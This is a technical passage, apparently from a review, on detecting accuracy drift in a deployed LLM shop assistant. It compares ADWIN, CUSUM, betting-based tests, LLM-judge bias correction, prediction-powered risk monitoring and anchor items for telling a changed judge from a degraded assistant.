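Şenol computed three signals that need no correct answer. For two of them, the model answers the same question three times. Consistency is the share of pairs of answers that agree, and stability measures how similar the three written explanations are. Coherence is high when neighbouring steps within an explanation don't contradict each other. For GPT-4o-mini with the full history, the averages were:

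| | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |

The warehouse example shows how a model can repeat the same wrong answer so consistently. Suppose warehouse B holds 40 crates, but the model wrote 30 at turn 8. At turn 9, another 15 crates arrive. All three attempts find 30 in the transcript, add 15 and answer 45, when the right answer is 55. The attempts agree, their wording is nearly the same, and no step contradicts the one before. Asking again exposes random mistakes, which differ between attempts, but not a mistake that every attempt starts from.

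ADWIN reacts to rises as well as falls, so with enough dialogues it could detect the increase in stability. But staff would take more stable answers as a good sign. Consistency did fall, but slowly, and mostly after the accuracy was lost.

Coherence was not much better as a warning of the scheduled changes. In the dialogues with summaries, a CUSUM on coherence detected between 5 and 8 of the 18 changes for each model. Coherence and accuracy both set off an alarm in 14 dialogues, and the coherence alarm came first in only 4 of them.

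Şenol didn't test token entropy, which may do better. Another untested idea from the study is to ask the question again without the history and compare the two answers. The shop could resend a customer's latest question with only the order record attached, and give ADWIN a 1 whenever the answers disagree. This targets the fault directly, but it would double the cost of each conversation checked.

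### An ADWIN with a missing term

Şenol's original ADWIN never raised an alarm because the code left out the variance term of the cut threshold. This probably had the effect of setting the variance σ² to 1, although the variance of values between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1/4. The detectors' input was the average of the last 20 turns, so a 100-turn dialogue gives 81 values. With σ² = 1 and δ = 0.002, the threshold for 81 values is lowest at the middle split, where it is 1.19. Two averages between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1, so with this threshold ADWIN could not have cut its window, whatever the model did.

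Şenol reran the affected analyses with a corrected ADWIN and with CUSUM, and no conclusion changed. This is plausible even for a detector that works correctly, because at δ = 0.002 the correction term alone puts the threshold for 81 values at 0.28 or more, while the scheduled changes lowered accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.3.

The episode is a good reason to test a monitor on a simulated fault before trusting it. If the shop feeds its detector a few thousand 0s followed by a few thousand 1s and the detector reports no change, the code is broken. Şenol also recommends first showing that a detector can fire on streams as long as the ones it will monitor.

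### No normal period to compare with

With the full history, accuracy started to fall at the first turn. The detectors used 20-turn averages and skipped the first 20 of them, so they couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40. By then accuracy had been near 10% for about 20 turns, and that level would have been their baseline.

Şenol set each detector's threshold on the dialogues with constant difficulty, aiming for a false alarm in at most 5% of them. But accuracy collapsed in those dialogues too, so most configurations that monitored accuracy had no threshold that met the target. Detectors that monitored the other signals caught at most 11% of the scheduled changes within 33 turns.

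A short normal period also makes ADWIN less sensitive. GPT-4o-mini was right 34% of the time over the first 20 turns and 9% over the next 80, a difference of 0.25. If ADWIN monitored whether each answer in a single dialogue was right, its threshold for a split after turn 20 would be 0.71, so it would miss the drop even with every label available. If it received all 30 dialogues together, lined up by turn, the threshold would be 0.08 and it would detect the drop.

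With the summaries, accuracy stayed high until the questions changed, so the detectors had a stable start. Yet a CUSUM on the true accuracy, with rules developed on GPT-4o-mini, detected only 6 of the 18 scheduled changes for Llama and 1 of 18 for Gemma. The remaining explanation is the shortage of data.

### How small a drop can one dialogue reveal?

Şenol derives a limit for a simple monitor that averages the last 20 answers and raises an alarm when the average falls below a bar. Suppose the model is normally right 80% of the time:

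1. A single right-or-wrong answer has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, so the average of 20 has one of 0.4/√20 = 0.089.
2. For a 5% chance of a false alarm, the bar must be 1.645 standard deviations below 0.8, at 0.653.
3. For an 80% chance of detection, the new accuracy must be 0.84 of its own standard deviations below the bar. That puts it at 0.56, where the standard deviation is 0.111.

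The smallest drop that this monitor can reliably detect is therefore 0.80 − 0.56 = 0.24. In general, if n is the number of answers in the average, the drop d must satisfy

d ≥ (z_{1−α} σ₀ + z_β σ₁) / √n

Here α is the chance of a false alarm and β is the chance of detection. The z values (1.645 and 0.84 above) are the matching points on a bell curve. The standard deviations of one answer before and after the drop are σ₀ and σ₁. Pooling six dialogues at the same turn raises n from 20 to 120, and pooling 18 raises it to 360.

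This limit is for a single look at the average. A monitor that looks at every turn from 34 to 100 has 67 chances of a false alarm, so each look needs a lower bar. Şenol also simulated the actual detectors and recorded how large a drop they needed for 80% detection within 33 turns. The last column of the table gives the drop at which ADWIN's variance form would cut by turn 100, if accuracy fell halfway through and ADWIN received every answer separately:

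| Dialogues pooled | Limit for one look | Limit for 67 looks | Simulated detectors | ADWIN at δ = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.38 | about 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 18 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The formula doesn't apply to ADWIN, which has no fixed window. ADWIN can use more than the last 20 answers, which helps, but it has to estimate the old accuracy and allow for many possible splits. For one dialogue, the correction term is the main obstacle to detecting a drop in accuracy. The Hoeffding form, which lacks that term, would need a drop of 0.49.

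Şenol also tried pooling on the real data. When CUSUM received the accuracy of six dialogues at a time, it detected all three patterns of scheduled change for both Llama and Gemma. The false-alarm rate is harder to judge because each model had only two pooled streams without a change. One of those four streams set off an alarm. Even two streams with no alarms are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 78%.

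### From one conversation to all customers

A stream of all the shop's requests has plenty of values, so if an update makes the assistant worse for everybody, ADWIN can detect even a small change in a signal that responds to the decline.

But the shop's stream is in order of arrival, and at any moment it mixes new conversations with old ones. Suppose 5% of requests come after the 20th turn of a conversation, and the assistant gets 90% of those wrong and 10% of the rest. The overall error rate is

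0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 10% = 14%

The figure is 14% every week, so ADWIN has no change to detect. It would react only if long conversations became more common or the collapse got worse. Lining up customers' conversations by turn reveals this fault, which pooling them by arrival time hides.

The shop can do that without a change detector by recording the turn number with each verdict and comparing error rates. In ten days, the checkers would see about 100 answers from late turns and 1,900 from earlier ones, and a gap between 90% and 10% would be obvious.

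### Twenty-one descriptors in place of the text

*Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* describes ProxyDrift, a system Microsoft built for its office suite. The suite has hundreds of millions of users, whose requests the developers are not allowed to read. After each session, a language model inside a protected environment fills in 17 descriptors of the request, such as its intent, subject, formality and emotional tone. Ordinary code adds four more, including language and length. Only the descriptors leave the protected environment, and the system totals them every day.

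ProxyDrift compares real traffic with the set of requests that the developers use for testing. For each descriptor it computes the Jensen–Shannon distance d, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. It then shuffles the test set's shares among the categories many times to find the average distance that chance would produce, and calculates an alignment score:

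alignment = max(0, 1 − d / average d after shuffling)

Suppose the shop's test requests are all in English, but 15% of its real requests are now in Spanish. The distance is 0.28. With only two languages, shuffling leaves the test set all English half the time and makes it all Spanish the other half, so the average distance is 0.55. The alignment is 1 − 0.28/0.55 = 0.49. ProxyDrift would label this "average", which is between "bad" (below one third) and "good" (two thirds or more).

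The overall score is a weighted average across the descriptors. Experts set the weights, and a descriptor counts for less if it mostly repeats information from others. For requests to create Excel files, Microsoft's old hand-written test set scored 0.28, while a synthetic set built to match real traffic scored 0.92. An LLM judge rated the assistant's accuracy at 3.71 out of 5 on the synthetic set and 4.29 on the old one, so the old tests had probably made the assistant look better than it was.

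These findings about test sets are useful, but they provide little evidence about ProxyDrift as an alarm because the evaluation includes no detection delays or false-alarm rates. The alignment score also doesn't depend on the order in which requests arrive, so somebody has to choose the period to compare. The shop could instead run ADWIN on individual descriptors, for example by feeding it a 1 for every message that the classifier marks as frustrated. The shop would have to keep the categories fixed, whereas Microsoft's own list went through a round of merging, splitting and rewording.

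The evidence on user satisfaction comes from people who clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Among 5,293 rated requests, 27% got a thumbs up. The share was 51% for requests to summarise something and only 7% for requests that showed frustration. (The paper's description of its data gives the overall rates for this set and a second one the other way round.)

Seven of the 21 descriptors had a stable but weak link with the ratings. The strongest removed less than 3% of the uncertainty about whether a user would be satisfied. These results compare different requests within the same data, so they don't show whether satisfaction falls when the mix of requests drifts, which the shop would want to know after an alarm. People who click are also a small and probably unusual group.

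In a second set, of 2,346 questions about Excel files, 29.5% of ratings were negative. The rate was somewhat higher for questions that depended on formulas, filters, charts or cell styles, but none of the four differences was statistically significant at the 5% level. The descriptors led Microsoft's engineers to a real fault, but the engineers had to inspect the software to confirm that it was dropping such details before the file reached the model. After Microsoft restored the details, the answers to 8 of 20 sampled complaints became satisfactory.

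### Embeddings of search queries and clinical notes

In 2023, before ProxyDrift, Gupta and colleagues compared histograms of text by applying the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the square of the distance above, to clusters of embeddings. Embeddings from Word2Vec, an older method that represents single words, were generally insensitive to drift, while those from two OpenAI models and Google's Universal Sentence Encoder did well on all three text collections.

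They also describe a deployment on the search bar of an online design platform. For two and a half months, the system compared each day's traffic with a baseline of 500,000 queries, covering 1.3 million queries in total. In the fifth week the divergence rose and stayed high. Most of the rise came from one cluster of queries that were either gibberish or not in English, and engineers had changed how the data pipeline handled such queries. Running ADWIN on that cluster's share of traffic could have raised an alarm without waiting for a full day's histogram, but it would have been no better than the histogram at distinguishing a change in the pipeline from a change in what people typed.

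More recently, *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on a model update with a known date. The data were clinical notes from the 60 days before and after the update in a hospital's rheumatology department, where an AI tool drafts the notes and doctors edit them. Detectors that kept learning how recent notes differed from earlier ones raised an alarm much sooner than detectors that used a fixed measure, such as distance from the average embedding.

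One version used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about the notes and the doctors' edits. It found that since the update, doctors had restructured drafts and deleted irrelevant text less often. Many of the rheumatologists also said that the notes had improved, so the alarm had correctly flagged an improvement.

A test on restaurant reviews suggests that the signal chosen for ADWIN can affect how quickly it detects a shift. Zhou and colleagues raised the share of reviews that mention ambiance from 52% to 88%. A detector that measured how similar each review's embedding was to a text about ambiance was slow, even though it had the right topic from the start. The version that learned to check whether a review mentions ambiance was the fastest of the practical methods. With that yes-or-no answer as its signal and 1,000 earlier reviews in its window, ADWIN would need about 67 new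 reviews to detect the shift.

Some shifts don't change the average embedding, so ADWIN run on the embedding's components would miss them. In *Persistent Homology for Distribution Drift Detection in LLM Embedding Streams*, Yang constructed shifts of this kind to test detectors other than ADWIN.

### Other direct tests of ADWIN

Apart from Şenol's study, direct tests are scarce. One appears in *Drift Detection for LLM Routing*, a blog post by praveenlavu about a system that sends each task to one of four models or tools and records whether the result passes a quality check. The system monitors each of the four with its own ADWIN, using δ = 0.002. In a simulation, one model's pass rate fell from 85% to 25% at step 300, and ADWIN raised an alarm about 18 steps later. The variance form predicts a delay of about 25 steps, so the result is unsurprising. But the test was a single run with invented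 outcomes, an immediate verdict on every task and a very large drop in pass rate.

Other researchers have applied older detectors to language model data without including ADWIN. *Who Drifted* (2026), for example, did this with scores from an LLM judge. ADWIN may have been left out partly out of habit. According to Żatuchin, commercial monitoring tools have settled on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for continuous measurements and the population stability index for categories. Both compare one batch of data with another, which suits a dashboard that updates once a day.

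## Can a few human labels or a model judge stand in for the missing answers?

The shop could use a second language model to mark every answer right or wrong. This LLM judge would return 10,000 verdicts a day within minutes, while the human checkers return 200 a day with a two-week delay. ADWIN can monitor the judge's verdicts as it does the human ones. But the judge makes mistakes too, and the way it grades can change without notice.

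### A ten-point rise that looks like seven

Suppose the judge flags 80% of wrong answers and passes 90% of right ones. When 10% of the assistant's answers are wrong, the judge flags

0.8 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 17%

If the true error rate doubles, it flags

0.8 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 24%

In general, let e be the true error rate, s the share of wrong answers that the judge flags, and c the share of right answers that it passes:

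flagged share = s × e + (1 − c) × (1 − e) = (1 − c) + (s + c − 1) × e

The term 1 − c doesn't depend on e, so the judge multiplies every change in the error rate by s + c − 1, which is 0.7 here. This factor, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags right and wrong answers equally often. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive the same relation for a model's accuracy in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

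With 100,000 earlier answers in the window, the variance form detects the rise from 17% to 24% after about 710 new answers, or less than two hours of traffic. It would need about 280 with a perfect judge. Detecting the same fault from the human verdicts takes 15.6 days, so even an imperfect judge can raise an alarm much sooner.

A bad judge loses most of this advantage, because the number of answers needed grows roughly with 1/J². Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, estimated J at 0.09 to 0.67 for two judges marking two models' answers to maths and biology exam questions. If the shop's judge flagged 29% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, J would be 0.09, and ADWIN would need about 67,000 new answers, nearly a week's worth.

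A judge can also catch a fault that leaves every label-free signal unchanged. After the switch to store-credit refunds, which raised the true error rate to 40%, a judge given the new policy flags 38% of answers, and ADWIN cuts its window after about 110 answers. A judge given the old policy still flags 17%.

### When the judge changes instead

Now suppose the assistant stays exactly as good as before, but the judge's provider updates the judge. It still flags 80% of wrong answers but passes only 82% of right ones. It now flags

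0.8 × 10% + 0.18 × 90% = 24%

ADWIN receives the same mixture of 0s and 1s as when the assistant's errors doubled, so it raises the same alarm. A more lenient judge could also hide a real fault. If the true error rate doubled while the share of wrong answers the judge missed rose from 20% to 55%, the flagged share would stay at 17%.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises teams to recheck a judge against human labels whenever its provider updates the model, and never to let a model judge itself. That is sensible, but a team can follow the first rule only if it knows about the update.

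An unchanged judge can still have different error rates for different models. In Fiedler's biology test, one of the two judges had a J of 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points, but the raw verdicts of both judges put it about 12 points behind. If the shop replaced a model like Qwen with a model like Gemma, ADWIN could report a serious decline even though the assistant had improved.

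### Correcting the judge with human verdicts

If the shop knows s and c, it can solve the formula above for the true error rate:

e = (flagged share − (1 − c)) / (s + c − 1)

A flagged share of 24% gives an estimated error rate of (0.24 − 0.10) / 0.7 = 20%. This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator from 1978, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to LLM judges. The correction gives staff an error rate they can interpret, but it wouldn't make ADWIN's alarm meaningfully faster, because it magnifies chance variation as much as the real change.

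The shop has to measure s and c on answers that people have checked, but it could use those same labels to count the assistant's errors directly. Lee and colleagues compare the two methods. With the judge in this example and an assistant that is 90% accurate, using the labels to measure the judge's errors gives an estimate with about 2.2 times the variance of the direct count. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers, was good enough to beat the direct count, though GPT-4.1-mini did beat it on an easier benchmark.

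Prediction-powered estimation avoids having to choose. It uses the judge's average on all items and corrects it by the bias that people measure on the items they check. For example, on one day:

1. The judge flags 2,400 of the 10,000 answers, or 24%.
2. People check 200 answers at random and find 36 wrong, or 18%.
3. On the same 200 answers, the judge flags 44, or 22%. It is therefore 4 points too high.
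4. The corrected estimate is 24% − 4% = 20%.

The human count alone would have given 18%. But the judge flagged a smaller share of answers in the sample than in the day's traffic, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly too few errors.

Full trust in the judge can backfire. At a true error rate of 10%, this correction varies more than the human count does, because the judge disagrees with people on 11% of answers. A refined version gives the judge a weight η (eta):

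estimate = human error rate + η × (judge's share on all items − judge's share on checked items)

With η = 0.6, the estimate in the example is 18% + 0.6 × 2% = 19.2%. With η = 0, it is the human count. The best weight at a 10% error rate is about 0.44, which makes 200 human checks as informative as about 290. This gain is useful but modest, given 10,000 verdicts a day.

### A bet against the approved error rate

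A corrected estimate still needs a rule for raising alarms, and a simple rule can raise false ones. *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for glide, a Python library for prediction-powered estimation, simulates 50 weeks in which an assistant's true rate of invented claims stays at 28%, below a limit of 30%. Each week the simulation computes a new confidence interval and raises an alarm if the whole interval lies above the limit. This produces four false alarms.

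An anytime-valid test allows a check after every item while the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a set level, whereas ADWIN's δ limits that chance only for a single step. One way to build such a test is through betting. Suppose the shop has approved the assistant at an error rate of 10%, and a gambler with a capital of 1 bets that the true rate is higher. Each wrong answer multiplies the capital by 1.9 and each right answer multiplies it by 0.9. If exactly 10% of answers are wrong, the expected multiplier is

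0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1

If fewer are wrong, it is below 1. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) explains that the gambler can't expect a profit under any betting scheme while the hypothesis is true. This holds even if the stakes depend on all earlier verdicts.

The capital can't become negative either. The gambler therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, because if the chance were higher, stopping at that point would give an expected capital above 1, which is impossible in such a game. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces this result, Ville's inequality, to a theorem about a gambler who keeps playing in the hope of winning the casino's entire capital.

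If the error rate is 20%, an average of one answer in five is wrong, so every five answers multiply the capital by 0.9⁴ × 1.9, or about 1.25. The capital passes 100 after about 105 verdicts. ADWIN, which isn't given the old error rate in advance, needs about 310 to detect the same rise in the error rate.

The comparison favors the bet because the bet starts at the same time as the fault. While the error rate is 10%, the gambler's capital shrinks by about a quarter with every ten verdicts, and after 1,000 verdicts it is less than a trillionth of its starting value. A fault that began then would take a long time to detect. To avoid this, the shop could start a new bet every month. If each bet has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, the shop should expect at most one false alarm in a hundred months, or about eight years.

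This guarantee requires that the chance of the next answer being wrong, given everything seen so far, never exceed 10%. The verdicts don't have to be independent, but the condition fails if one customer gets the same wrong answer four times in a row.

### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

Zhang and colleagues combine the corrected estimate with an anytime-valid limit. "Risk" here means expected loss, which for the shop is the error rate. Their monitor tests two hypotheses:

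- **No harmful change.** The average risk since monitoring began never exceeds the risk before deployment by more than a tolerance that the user chooses.
- **Harmful change.** At some point it does.

At each step, the monitor uses a few labelled items and many unlabelled ones to compute a lower bound on the average risk so far. It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the original risk plus the tolerance. If there is no harmful change, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T, where δ_S covers errors in the upper bound and δ_T errors in the lower one. A bad model for supplying the missing labels delays the alarm, but this guarantee holds however bad the model is, because human labels correct its bias.

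Zhang and colleagues monitored a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, as it answered questions from several benchmarks. Each step supplied one labelled answer and 15 unlabelled ones, and another language model filled in the missing labels. From step 200, the researchers added questions that the small model couldn't answer. The 200 good steps held the average down, so the true average risk didn't pass the permitted level until step 280. The prediction-powered monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, roughly 30 steps before a monitor that used only the human labels.

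Alarms came earlier with a better labelling model, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 compared with step 509 with a small Qwen model. Choosing the weight η from recent data made them 11 to 21 steps earlier than a fixed weight of 1 did. These tests used a loose setting that allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm over the whole run, so a stricter monitor would have raised alarms later.

Zhang and colleagues also explain why the gain is limited. A corrected estimate can fall anywhere between −η and 1 + η, so they have to rescale it to fit between 0 and 1, which divides every real change by 1 + 2η. The method beats human labels alone only if the judge reduces the variance enough to make up for these smaller changes. The shop would also have to rescale corrected values if it gave them to ADWIN.

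### A correction that is 14 days old

The guarantee holds only if every round has some labels, and the shop has none for the last 14 days. It could wait for each day's labels to arrive and then combine them with the judge's verdicts from that day. The correction would then be valid, but any alarm would come at least 14 days after a fault. The judge would shorten only the 1.6 days that ADWIN then needs to detect a doubling of errors.

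The shop could instead correct today's judge with verdicts on answers from two weeks ago. The table compares two such corrections, subtracting the judge's old bias of 7 points and using the old values of s and c in the Rogan–Gladen formula.

| Situation | Judge flags | Old bias subtracted | Formula with old s and c | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 17% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Errors double | 24% | 17% | 20% | 20% |
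| The judge becomes stricter | 24% | 17% | 20% | 10% |
| New refund policy, unknown to the judge | 17% | 10% | 10% | 40% |

Subtracting the old bias corrects the estimate's starting level, but the estimated change is still too small, at seven points. Lee and colleagues show in simulations that this kind of correction becomes biased when the model's accuracy differs between the labelled data and the new data, which is the situation a monitor has to detect. The Rogan–Gladen formula handles a change in accuracy correctly as long as s and c stay the same. They don't in the last two rows, and the resulting error shows up in the human verdicts only after two more weeks.

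Zhang and colleagues extend their method to labels that arrive only every k-th step. For the steps in between, they use a bound based on unlabelled scores, which again requires an assumption about how often those scores produce false flags. *Extending Prediction-Powered Inference through Conformal Prediction* (2025) also deals with occasional labels. In a test on forest data, its method detected excessive risk much faster than a method using only labelled items, with few false positives. Occasional labels can still be recent, though, and all of the shop's labels are old.

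It would be better for the checkers to check fewer answers, but to do so on the day the assistant gives them. At 50 verdicts a day, ADWIN would have the 310 it needs in about six days, without a model judge and with a quarter of the work. Those verdicts would also supply the current labels that a prediction-powered monitor requires.

### Anchor items

In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li proposes a way to tell whether the judge has changed or the assistant has become worse. Before monitoring begins, people score a fixed set of the assistant's answers, called anchors. The current judge then scores them repeatedly during monitoring. Changes in the assistant can't affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores changes, the judge must have changed.

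Li runs two betting processes side by side. The main one bets that the quality of new answers has fallen below an acceptable level. It uses a cheap judge on every answer and a stronger judge on a sample. The anchor process bets that the gap between the strong judge and the human scores has moved, in either direction. A rule then combines the alarms:

- If neither process raises an alarm, the verdict is "none".
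- If the anchor process raises an alarm before the main one, or no more than W items after it, the verdict is "judge".
- If only the main process raises an alarm, or the anchor alarm comes more than W items later, the verdict is "system".

The waiting period W is needed because a stricter judge also lowers the scores of new answers, which can trigger the main process before the anchors show that the judge has changed.

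The experiments used real answers with human ratings, arranged in streams of 1,200 items with a change after item 300. The judge scored one of 200 anchors after every fifth item. In one test, Li silently replaced the strong judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores on most criteria. The rule identified a changed judge in all 60 runs on assistant answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors and one check per 20 items, it did so in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

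Li points out that this was an easy case for the rule, because the main process reacts only to falling scores and a lenient judge raises them. A stricter scoring prompt, which lowers scores, was a harder test. On assistant answers with W = 300, the rule correctly attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 runs and wrongly attributed it to the assistant in the other ten. With W = 50, it made 29 such errors. On summaries, where the prompt lowered scores further, it made none with W = 300.

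Li also gave the anchor scores to two older methods. The table shows the results on assistant answers:

| Method | False alarms without any change | Lenient judge detected | Stricter judge detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor betting process | 3% | 97% | 97% |
| z-test repeated after every score | 75% | 73% | 73% |
| Page–Hinkley, calibrated on unchanged streams | 8% | 8% | 65% |

Page–Hinkley detected the lenient judge no more often than it raised false alarms, so its alarms provided no useful evidence of that change. The 97% for the betting process differs from the 60 out of 60 above, probably because this comparison excludes two alarms that came before the change.

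ADWIN wasn't in the comparison, but by its formula it would have missed the lenient judge too. There were 60 anchor scores before the change and 180 after it. For that split, the correction term alone puts the variance form's threshold at 0.13, while Li's rescaled gap changed by less than 0.04. ADWIN also has to estimate the original gap from those 60 scores, whereas the betting process is given the exact value because the original judge scored every anchor in advance.

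The shop could build an anchor set from 100 right and 100 wrong answers and have the judge score all of them every day, which adds 2% to the judge's work. If the judge started flagging 18 of the right answers instead of 10, staff would know that a change in the judge caused the jump to 24%. They could also put the new value of c into the formula and recover the true error rate of 10%.

However, people have to update the human verdicts on anchors whenever the shop's policies change, just as they do the expected answers to probe prompts. Because anchors are old answers, they also can't show that the judge has become worse at judging a new assistant, as happened with Gemma in Fiedler's test. The shop therefore needs human verdicts on new answers after it replaces its model. More generally, Xie notes that a detected change may require a team to suspend its old calibration and rebuild it.

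### Has the average changed, or is it too high?

Suppose the shop has accurate verdicts on 200 answers a day and can ignore the delay. ADWIN and a risk monitor would still respond differently, because ADWIN compares two parts of its window, while a risk monitor compares the error rate with a fixed, approved level.

Suppose the error rate starts at the approved 10% and climbs by one percentage point every 30 days. If ADWIN uses the variance form and discards the whole older part at each cut, it raises four alarms in the first year:

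| Day of alarm | Average in the older part | Average in the newer part | True error rate that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116 | 11.0% | 12.9% | 13.9% |
| 179 | 12.9% | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| 244 | 15.0% | 17.1% | 18.1% |
| 311 | 17.1% | 19.3% | 20.4% |

Each alarm marks a rise of about two points, and the higher level then becomes ADWIN's baseline. Staff who judge each alarm separately might accept four such rises, even though the error rate has more than doubled.

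A monthly bet against the approved 10% error rate works better here. Catching small rises requires smaller stakes, so a wrong answer multiplies the capital by 1.18 and a right one by 0.98. On this decline, the bet that starts on day 30 reaches 100 on about day 54, less than half the time ADWIN takes. Each later bet reaches 100 in fewer days, because the error rate keeps rising while the bet is still against 10%.

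If the decline stops early, ADWIN may miss it. Suppose the error rate climbs at the same speed for 45 days and then stays at 11.5%, which means 150 extra wrong answers a day. Unless chance exaggerates the difference, no split in ADWIN's window reaches its threshold. The bet succeeds on about day 56, and each later monthly bet takes about 20 days to succeed, so the shop keeps getting reminders until somebody fixes the assistant or approves the new level.

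Risk monitors also differ in what they compare with the fixed level. Zhang and colleagues, like *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use the average since monitoring began, so a good early record can hide a recent fault. In a second simulation by glide, the rate of invented claims rises slowly from 28% after week 15. It passes the 30% limit in week 18, but the average since the start doesn't pass it until week 25. The alarm comes in week 38, when the current rate is about 55%. By the variance form, ADWIN would cut at about week 40 if it received only the 20 human verdicts from each week.

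*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) instead uses testing by betting to check whether the risk exceeds the permitted level at any time. This is closer to what the shop wants to know, because a later violation counts even if the risk was acceptable earlier.

A risk monitor with a fixed level can also miss a large rise in errors below that level. If the assistant's error rate rises from 5% to 9%, it nearly doubles but stays below the approved 10%, so the monitor should raise no alarm. With 3,000 earlier verdicts in its window, ADWIN would detect this rise after about 1,400 new verdicts, or a week of checking.
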